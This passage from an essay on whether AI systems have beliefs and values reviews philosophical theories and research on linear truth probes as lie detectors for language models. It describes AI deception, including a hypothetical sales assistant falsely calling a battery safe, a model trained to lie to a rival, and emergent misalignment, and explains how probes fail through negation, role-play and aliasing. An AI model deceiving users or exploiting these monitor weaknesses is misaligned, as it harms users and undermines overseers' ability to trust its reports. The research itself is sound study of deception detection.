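| Representationalism, as in Jerry Fodor | An internal state with the right content that causes behavior roughly as common sense expects | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that desires have in a scientific theory of human minds | Perhaps not, since the agent's internal workings differ so much from ours |

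The agent has a desire according to theories that treat desire as a pattern of dispositions and theories that treat it as a state beneath them. The doubts come from theories that require consciousness or humanlike machinery. So someone who rejects superficialism because it seems to attribute values to machines too readily may find representationalism no stricter.

The designers wrote the agent's goals into a file in plain English, so representationalists can easily credit it with desires and can find them by opening the file, without a probe. But it isn't obvious that the sentence in the file is a desire. The battery assistant's instructions also contain an English sentence about closing sales, which has content and strongly affects what the assistant does. The same is true of a memo that a manager pins above a clerk's desk, and the memo is not the clerk's desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini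 could reply that the agent's program gives the sentence a role in planning which the memo lacks. That seems right, but then the sentence counts as a desire mostly because of its role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that representationalists needn't agree on what belief requires besides having the representation, and the same difficulty arises for desire.

Wanting to hold a party is also much less than valuing parties or friendship. If someone replaced the goal in the file, the agent would presumably start planning something else and not return to the party.

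### The case for looking underneath

The main argument for representationalism is that it explains things that a list of dispositions only describes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, use an old card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, though the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by saying that the second group's belief about the task contained negations, and that people had to translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart" before acting on it. The dispositionalist's claim that the second group had a disposition to sort slowly is true but doesn't explain why they were slow.

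Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a classic study, people spent time on the extremely boring task of turning knobs, then agreed to tell others that it was fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later reported liking the task more than those paid $20. The standard explanation is that $20 justified the lie, while the people paid $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are particular internal states that interact according to psychological laws.

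They explain conflicting attitudes the same way. Someone like Juliet, who argues for racial equality but shows bias in her reactions, has two stored beliefs. One is available to the systems that control speech and conscious planning, and the other affects quicker, less deliberate behavior. The distinction between storage and access lets them explain when each belief shows up. One could extend this to values. Perhaps the battery assistant represents customers' safety as important, and uses that representation when it plans a hospital's power supply but not when it talks to buyers. An engineer would want to know that, because it would suggest where to intervene.

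A superficialist can agree with all of this and still say that the representations only produce the attitude. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this answer. They think we should identify a thing with whatever best explains its behavior, so if representations explain everything important about beliefs, then beliefs are representations. They accept the parallel conclusion about personality, and suggest that a fuller theory might reduce traits to mental structures as well. Anyone who thinks that being an extravert would still consist in having a pattern of dispositions, even after neuroscientists had explained that pattern, will not accept their principle.

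Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, add two arguments. One is that the cases Schwitzgebel groups together as in-between involve quite different underlying states. A man who can no longer recall his old friend Konstantin's name, but picks it out of a list, still has the memory and has trouble retrieving it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues otherwise in debates, has contradictory beliefs. They think dispositionalism neglects such differences. But it can account for them, because the dispositions differ too. A hint helps with a forgotten name but doesn't settle Antonio's views on God.

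Their other argument is more serious. They start from Chisholm's familiar point that what a belief leads someone to do depends on the rest of that person's mind, and conclude that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern. A person who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may get up to catch a train or stay in bed. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena leads most people to do almost nothing. Lewis's method of defining all mental states together, which Schwitzgebel borrows, can account for these interactions, but it makes the definition of a single belief far more complicated than a familiar stereotype.

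Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information, not attitudes, and that how people use the information depends on their attitudes. They accept that personality traits such as greed have characteristic patterns. Valuing seems closer to greed than to knowing where Napoleon died. A person who values honesty will tend to correct mistakes in their own favor, dislike misleading people and admire candor in others, whatever else they want. So even if the argument refutes superficialism about belief, it may not refute superficialism about valuing.

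### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel thinks representationalism buys its explanations with unsupported claims about how minds work. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) lists four commitments of what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, a view in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum:

- *Presence*: believing something normally requires a representation with that content somewhere in the mind.
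- *Discreteness*: the representation is either there or not there, apart from brief or rare exceptions.
- *Kinematics*: beliefs and desires produce rational action by interacting causally, in virtue of their specific contents or of internal features that correspond to those contents.
- *Specificity*: on any given occasion, particular beliefs and desires become active and other closely related ones don't.

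If Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, she may be acting on the belief that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is beer in the refrigerator door, or that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, or that there is probably some beer where her roommate usually puts it. Just nine features, such as brand, number and location, with ten possible values each, give a billion candidate beliefs. If Kinematics and Specificity are true, some exact subset of these must have caused her to stand up. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. He regards it as a pseudo-problem created by the theory, and compares it to looking for the one sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War.

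A representationalist might answer that Cynthia has a single rich representation, something like an annotated map of her kitchen, and that all these sentences describe parts of it. But then she can believe something without having a representation with just that content, so Presence is false. She also couldn't use the whole map at once, so the representationalist would have to say which parts were active when she stood up, which raises the original question again.

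A similar problem arises about what Cynthia has stored. She can't plausibly store a billion beliefs about beer, so representationalists say that she stores a few core beliefs and holds the rest tacitly, because she could quickly derive them. This counts too much as belief. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly derive that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but most of them presumably don't believe it until they do the sum. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could tell the two kinds of belief apart, because people should confirm a stored belief (that there are eight planets) faster than a derived one (that there are fewer than 127). They allow that other things also affect reaction times, and that recalling a rarely used password may take longer than making a new inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the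 effect from the time it takes to process the words.

These problems carry over to values. Suppose a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake. The state that moved her might represent honesty as valuable, or fairness to shopkeepers, or being someone her mother would be proud of. On a strict version of the layer account, there must be a fact about which of these she represents, and that fact determines what she values. A surface theorist would ask what she does when she finds a wallet or fills in a tax return, and could accept that several descriptions of her values are equally good.

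These questions may be easier to answer for language models than for people, because researchers can alter one internal state, leave the rest of the model alone and see which inferences and plans change. They might find that a specific representation caused a specific action. They might also find that every alteration shifts a family of related claims, which would be a good reason to think Schwitzgebel is right about these systems too.

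### Is the surface account unscientific?

In reply to the charge that his view lacks depth, Schwitzgebel agrees that deep explanations are better when we have them. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he compares the representationalist to someone who insists that extraverts have an internal switch flipped to "E", because otherwise nothing inside them would explain their behavior. Something inside them does explain it, but we don't have to define extraversion by a simple guess about what that is. He contrasts the representationalist's guess about belief with the claim that the visual system represents motion, which has good empirical support.

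Schwitzgebel is also willing to say that a person has contradictory representations, if the evidence about the mind's architecture is good enough, but he insists that "representation is not belief". To make sense of the claim that an implicit sexist believes both that women are men's equals and that they aren't, we have to explain that he acts like an egalitarian in some respects and like a sexist in others. Schwitzgebel says this explanation already describes the man's dispositions, and calling them two beliefs adds nothing.

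This works well against the view that beliefs are stored sentences, but Moore and Botterill don't hold that view. They think beliefs can also be like maps, pictures or memories of a smell, and that it is sometimes vague what a person really believes. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) presents a dilemma that applies to them too. Representationalists who count a system as storing a representation whenever it has the right dispositions are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they instead make specific claims about how the system works, those claims are more likely to be false and are further from what we usually want to know about people. The dilemma isn't decisive, because a risky claim can still be true, and researchers are well placed to test such claims about language models.

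Jahn and Beck think the current dispute about belief is mainly about what we want the concept to do. Representationalists want a concept that cognitive science can use in its explanations. Dispositionalists want one that helps us predict how people will act when it matters, and that encourages people to examine how they live instead of trusting what they say about themselves. Jahn and Beck expect the same division over valuing, with an extra complication. Someone might choose the surface account because it promotes self-examination, apply it to herself and discover that she only says she values self-examination. She would then have lost her reason for choosing the account. They also leave room for pluralism, the view that each account is right for some purposes.

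### What would make Schwitzgebel change his mind

In 2016, Schwitzgebel said that cognitive science might one day identify the architectural structure that a person has if they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school, and that he would then abandon dispositionalism. This looks like an important concession to someone who wants internal evidence to settle what a model values.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, since even a perfect correlation between the pattern and an inner structure wouldn't refute superficialism. In the same discussion he argued that aliens with our behavior and experiences but a different architecture would have beliefs, and a discovery about human brains wouldn't affect that argument. The concession fits much better with another of his objections to representationalism, that the science is too messy and uncertain to justify commitment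 to any one architecture, because a discovery would answer that objection.

By 2022 he had separated the two objections. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* he says that a superficialist can accept an underlying representational architecture, and he describes his own opposition to such an architecture as an empirical guess or bet. In a reply to a reader, he adds that if Mandelbaum's account of the architecture were perfect, it would create a new "reference magnet" for the word "belief", a natural category that the word's meaning would tend to settle on. This would weaken the case for superficialism but maybe not destroy it.

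The word "malaria" shows how such a change can happen. It comes from the Italian for "bad air", which people once blamed for the fevers. After scientists found the parasite, it made sense to use the word for the infection, because the infection explained the fevers and doctors could use it to predict their course and decide what to treat. If a single inner structure played the same role for the dispositions we call valuing, we might have good reason to use the word for that structure.

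Suppose researchers thought they had found such a structure in the battery assistant, a state that was its valuing of customers' safety. They would need to show that the state specifically represented safety as valuable, rather than representing a battery as unsafe or a safety inspector's approval as valuable. They would need to find it whenever the model had the pattern of dispositions for valuing safety, and only then, including in tasks and languages they hadn't used to find it. They would also need to show that altering it changed what the assistant planned, noticed and recommended, as a change of values would, and didn't merely make the assistant write more sentences about safety.

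Even this might not be enough, because Schwitzgebel wanted a structure that people in general have if they have the belief. A vector from one model is a list of numbers whose significance depends on that model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A separately trained model would generally need a different vector, and a human brain has nothing in that format. A precise finding about one model could therefore be like finding the "E" switch in one extravert, in that it would explain how this system comes to have the pattern but wouldn't show what valuing is.

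Researchers could describe their finding more abstractly, as a state that represents safety as good and guides planning accordingly. Other models and people could share such a state. But the more abstract the description, the closer it comes to the liberal representationalism that Schwitzgebel considers dispositionalism under another name. There may be a state between these two levels of abstraction, such as a form of computation that many models and brains share and that nobody could have predicted from their behavior. Finding it would require comparing many different systems, so a probe for a single model would not be enough, however accurate it was.

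### Valuing without consciousness

The layer account, as Jahn and Beck state it, doesn't mention consciousness. Schwitzgebel's account does, so he would need something like belief* to say what an unconscious model values. One can extrapolate from his conditions for belief* to a counterpart for valuing, with an asterisk to match. The following list is an extrapolation, not his own proposal. A model values* something, X, if, roughly:

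- it consistently treats X as important when someone asks, however they phrase the question;
- it acts to protect or promote X when the occasion arises, without a reminder and at some cost to its other goals;
- it notices considerations about X that nobody has pointed out;
- when a plan threatens X, it commonly revises the plan or objects to it, or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later;
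- when it learns that it has damaged X, it tends to admit this, repair what it can and act differently afterwards;
- all this is fairly stable across personas and instructions, and whether or not anyone is watching, unless the model gets a reason that bears on how much X matters.

The condition about damage stands in for Scheffler's emotional susceptibility, as far as behavior can. The condition about noticing comes from the idea that desires influence attention, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu. Like belief*, valuing* describes internal states only by what they help the model do.

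In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel complains that psychologists' values questionnaires, such as one that asks people how important power is to them, measure what people say rather than how they live. Asking a model how important honesty is to it would have the same weakness. The cost condition is more demanding. Suppose a coding assistant can't get a program to pass its tests and could easily report that it had. If it tells the user about the failure, even though nobody has mentioned honesty and the user will be disappointed, it has shown a small part of the pattern that makes up valuing honesty. The battery assistant does badly on this condition because a sales target is enough to make it say something false.

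Honesty also depends on belief* in a way that most other values don't. Being honest means, at least, not asserting what one believes to be false, so a model has to have a settled belief* about something before it can be dishonest about it. A model that calls waffles better than eggs in one conversation and worse in the next may have no settled belief* about which is better. Writing a liar's lines in a novel doesn't count against a model's honesty either, but misleading someone with true statements does. An assistant that never says anything false, but answers a question about whether a battery can catch fire by praising its warranty, has some of the dispositions for valuing* honesty and lacks others. It may be an in-between case.

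A model could also avoid falsehoods without valuing* honesty at all. Philosophers who write about desire discuss a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off, although he doesn't enjoy the music or want to hear the news. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition comes from reasoning toward its basic goals, and not when it comes from habit. A superficialist can't use that test directly, because it depends on how the disposition arises, but can point out that the radio man lacks most of the other dispositions we would expect of someone who valued having radios on, such as planning his day around them or trying to repair a broken one. Likewise, a model has at most a habit of accuracy if it never states a falsehood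 but will readily design a misleading advertisement and see nothing to correct afterwards.

How much the asterisk leaves out depends on the value. Feeling is a large part of valuing a marriage but can matter less to valuing honesty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it conceivable that an agent could act from duty, as Kant describes, without taking any pleasure in it. We would not ordinarily deny that a person values honesty if they tell the truth to their real disadvantage, without any warm feelings about it.

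## What a truth probe measures

Whether a model is being honest depends partly on what it believes*, and a truth probe offers evidence about that without relying on the model's own answers. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Training sets the weights, so what a probe measures depends heavily on the examples researchers give it.

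### From statements to a score

The examples are labeled statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). Researchers usually take the activation from a single layer, at the last word or the period. They use the end of the statement because information in these models flows only forward. At the first word of "The earth is round", the model has not yet processed "round", so nothing it computes there can depend on whether the statement is true (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*).

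Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to find where in a model to probe for truth. They asked LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and swapped in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the sentence was about Toronto. Swaps in three places pushed the answer toward TRUE: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and just before the answer. They took their readings at the end of the statement, where the model seems to have combined the words into a claim but not yet computed an answer.

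The simplest way to get the weights is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements, μ⁻ is the average for false ones, and θ is a truth direction. The score of a new activation x is

s(x) = θ · (x − m),

where m is the point halfway between the two averages, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new statement with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, so the probe classifies it as true. One with the activation (1.2, 0) scores −1.6, so the probe classifies it as false. The second number, which might record the topic, doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for true and false statements.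 Activations that score zero lie on a boundary between the two classes, and θ is perpendicular to that boundary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines a truth direction in this way, as the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Researchers often put the score s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns 1 into 0.73 and −1.6 into 0.17. Training fits these numbers to the researchers' labels, so 0.73 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the researchers would label the statement "true", not the model's confidence in the statement.

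The other common method, logistic regression, finds the weights that make the labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another property overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression may tilt the probe's direction to reduce interference from that property. The probe can then classify statements very well while still pointing somewhat away from the direction along which the model represents truth.

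A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred statements perfectly by chance, so researchers test it on statements left out of its training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%. This kind of test is too easy if the test set contains near-copies of the training statements. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), which studied probes for coherent and incoherent statements, avoided this problem by keeping each statement and its rewordings on the same side of the split. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 79%, where guessing would get 50%. Classifiers given only the words, the letters or the length of the text got between 49% and 54%, so the probe was probably detecting something the model had computed and not just the wording.

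### The trouble with "not"

Early work on truth probes mostly consisted of devising harder tests for them. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on the activations for about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. To check that it wasn't just learning facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they did this at five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. The results were good enough to suggest that the models had some general representation of truth.

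Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results, with accuracies between 69% and 97% depending on the topic and layer. They then tested probes on statements negated with "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had correctly classified about 81% to 83% of scientific facts did so for only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original scientific facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

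A probe that does worse than chance is detecting something, which may be what Marks and Tegmark call close association. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together whether or not there is a "not" between them. The original datasets contained hardly any negations, and statements whose words went together were usually true, so a probe could do well on them without distinguishing association from truth.

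Another possibility is that truth probes measure how probable a statement is. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country as the continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of statements about cities correlated with their probability at 0.85, but at −0.63 when the statements were negated. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claims to separate likely text from unlikely text. On datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, these probes did worse than chance at picking out the true ones. Truth probes must therefore be measuring something besides probability.

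Larger models separated true statements from false ones more consistently. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion version, statements of both forms separated along the same direction. For the two larger models, probes trained only on these comparisons could tell whether statements about the English meanings of Spanish words were true with more than 95% accuracy. This is hard to explain unless the probes were detecting truth, or something close to it, in both tasks.

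Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, then explained the failure on negations. They found two relevant directions in each model they examined. Along a general direction, g, true statements separate from false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along a second direction, p, they also separate, but the sign flips for negated statements. Affirmative statements therefore separate along g + p and negated ones along g − p. In a simplified version, a probe trained only on affirmative statements points along g + p, and its score for a true negated statement is proportional to

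(g − p) · (g + p) = |g|² − |p|².

If p is longer than g, this is negative, so the probe classifies the true statement as false. Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers isolate g. A classifier based on g detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%.

In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether g might itself be a mixture of narrower features, which could give different results on, say, French text. Bürger agreed this was possible but pointed out that the direction still worked on new topics and new kinds of statement. The number of directions may also depend on what a model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small models one direction is enough for facts the model knows.

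### Four conditions for something like a belief

Even a probe that handles negation could be tracking a property other than truth. Researchers have to train it on statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, or to be what most Westerners believe. More data of the same kind won't separate these properties from truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as something like a belief.

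- *Accuracy*: what we decode from the representation is mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, don't change when someone rewords the statement, and extend to logical combinations. If we can decode "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", we should be able to decode the two joined by "and".
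- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why these models do so well. Accuracy is a weak test by itself, since the probes that failed on negations were accurate on their own datasets. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that was confident it was even and equally confident it was odd would fail. But the claims most Westerners believe are fairly coherent too, so a probe could pass this test while tracking popular opinion rather than truth.

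Use is the hardest condition to check, because we can't say what using a belief should look like without some idea of what the model is trying to do. A model trying to inform people and one trying to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on both whole activations and single attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on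 some standard philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism.

This is better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein had. They reported weak evidence against uniformity because Marks and Tegmark had found that statements about cities and their negations separated along different directions. The 2026 result suggests that the narrow training data were partly responsible. Coherence remains the weak point. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested probes on transformed versions of the original statements, also concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. This makes it harder to call the representation a belief. If a person's opinion on whether the earth orbits the sun changed with the wording of the question, that would be an in-between case of belief at best.

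A superficialist would accept some of these conditions and not others. Coherence resembles the requirement that a model with a belief* rarely deny what plainly follows from it, and use resembles the requirement that the belief* affect what the model goes on to write. But uniformity concerns only the format of the representation. A model that stored truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another could have exactly the same dispositions as a model with a single format. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity fits poorly with theories that don't require internal representations, but they defend it on practical grounds, because nobody could decode beliefs on a new subject if every subject had a different code. So a failure of uniformity would be a problem for the engineer with the probe, but it wouldn't show that the battery assistant lacked beliefs.

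They also had a practical reason to look inside language models, which offered so little behavior to study. The models had no bodies, made no long-term plans and couldn't collect on a bet. This reason is weaker for current models, which carry out long tasks as agents and leave a record of what they did.

### Does the reading follow the character?

A model told to be Aristotle will say that the sun goes around the earth. If a truth probe then classified that claim as true, either the model's representation of the world would have changed with the role or the probe would have been tracking the role all along. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether this happens in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements the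 character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

The probes were trained on plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, with the scale set so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The model was then put into character in several ways, from a system prompt to further training. The prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, and training on 300 examples of questions answered in character made it even more convincing. But that training raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

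Playing Darwin lowered the truth probe's scores more for falsehoods he would have rejected than for those he would have accepted. The same was true for all 15 characters, whether the researchers used a prompt or the 300 examples. The direction that separated accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say.

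Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the models' behavior. They wrote one of the character's false claims into the model's side of the conversation, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. After training on the 300 examples, the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time, often backing down while staying in character. It reasoned consistently from the claim in 35% of cases. A superficialist would count these behaviors as dispositions and conclude that the model mostly lacked Darwin's belief, despite readily stating it.

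Results differed with Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the model's own reflections in that voice. Probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended those beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change in the probe readings came from emergent misalignment rather than role-play. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28. Across a wider range of false statements, the model stood by its claim 56% of the time and reasoned from it 82% of the time. Only about 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, so the change inside the model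 was easy to miss in ordinary conversation.

The probe's score only loosely predicted whether the model would stand by an individual statement. The model stood by its claim about 7% of the time when the statement scored one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it scored one standard deviation above. An engineer who knew only the score would often be wrong about whether the model would back down.

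### Recovering the default belief

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly measured how a model in character represents statements written by someone else. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes can detect falsehoods that a model in character writes itself. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they had one answer in character and one from the same model as the ordinary assistant. They treat the assistant's consistent answers as the model's default belief. They then tested eight earlier probes, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat.

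The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always scores the false answer higher gets 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Answers under their original prompts | Both answers under the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
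|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| A similar contrast, with labels and logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
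| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column of results, the false answers always came after a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. Most of the earlier probes scored quite well on this test. In the next column, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. Several probes' scores fell sharply, and three of them did worse than chance.

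The last column helps to explain why. In this test, the researchers might ask the model for 7 + 6 and tell it to put the answer in square brackets. The response is either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. Nearly every earlier probe rated the false answer as more truthful. The exception was the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", but it tended to give reversed readings on other tests, so its high score here isn't reassuring.

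The new probe did much better because its training data included cases where the system prompt required a wrong answer, which let it distinguish truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising given that training. Its score of 0.976 on characters it had never seen is more impressive, and suggests that a probe can usually still read a model's default belief while the model plays someone who denies it. That fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that ordinary role-play barely changes the representation of truth.

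Probes trained on the same kind of plain statements did badly for von Klinski and colleagues but worked for Sturgeon and colleagues on the same model. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Sturgeon and colleagues found that such a probe transferred well to chat at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more confounding properties remain to be found. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confounders almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. Some other, unknown confounder must have affected its score.

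### Aliasing

If two properties agree on every training example, the examples don't determine which one a probe learns to track. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing, and it can make a probe's output the opposite of the truth even though the truth can still be read from the model.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second represents the prescribed answer and is 2 if the task requires the model to affirm the statement and −2 if the task requires the model to deny it. When the task is to be honest, the two numbers always have the same sign, so true statements have the activation (1, 2) and false ones have (−1, −2). The average for true statements minus the average for false ones is (2, 4), so a probe trained on these examples points along (1, 2).

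Now put the model in a situation where it must lie. A true statement that it has to deny has the activation (1, −2), and the probe gives it a score of

1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 1 − 4 = −3.

When the model has to affirm a false statement, the activation is (−1, 2) and the probe's score is 3. The probe now ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0. The first number in the activation still records the truth exactly as before, though someone looking at the AUROC might well conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

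Training the probe on both situations fixes this. The true statements are then a mixture of (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average (1, 0), and the false ones average (−1, 0). The new direction is (2, 0), which does not depend on the prescribed answer and classifies every statement correctly. Adding negated statements to a training set works the same way, and Jayabahu compares the prescribed answer to the second direction that Bürger and colleagues found.

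To see whether this happens in real models, Jayabahu used a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

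The probe that scored 0.006 as a detector of truth would have scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The two scores must add up to 1 because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so they describe the same result.

A probe trained only on honest conversations doesn't have to fail this way. Such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models in the experiment, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In the toy example, if the second number were half the prescribed answer instead of twice it, the probe would point along (1, 0.5) and give the denied truth a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is still positive. Whether the reading reverses depends on how strongly the activations encode each property, which researchers can't learn from honest conversations alone.

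In Jayabahu's comparison, training on both kinds of conversation also gave the probes about twice as many examples. The comparison proves that the bit was still readable, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra examples rather than from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The remedy also requires labeled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model not yet caught lying may not have.

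Training a new probe for each condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each one. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single fixed probe, trained on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations across all the variants. For one variant, both probes scored perfectly on ally conversations they hadn't seen, but on rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

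Keeping the same probe isn't always better, though. When Jayabahu applied probes from this game to a related task, their scores fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Sturgeon and colleagues faced both problems because the heavier kinds of training rotated the truth direction, so they also checked their main results with the original probe. The rise in false statements under emergent misalignment was at least as large on the original probe, so retraining the probe probably doesn't explain it. With Open Character Training, a new probe gave lower scores to modern truths that people in the character's era would have rejected. The original probe didn't show this drop, but when asked, the model denied modern truths more often, by 37.5 percentage points.

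The battery assistant's sales target makes aliasing possible. If the engineer trained the probe on ordinary conversations, in which the assistant's task was to be accurate, the probe may be tracking what the assistant is supposed to say. In the toy example, "This battery is safe" is a false statement that the assistant has to affirm, so it scores 3 and looks true. Aliasing here would therefore make the engineer miss the lie. But the engineer got a reading of "false", so if that reading is mistaken, it needs a different explanation. For instance, the company might also have told the assistant to answer only in complete paragraphs. A probe that confuses truth with compliance could then classify the short reply as false because it broke that rule.

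### What a good reading licenses

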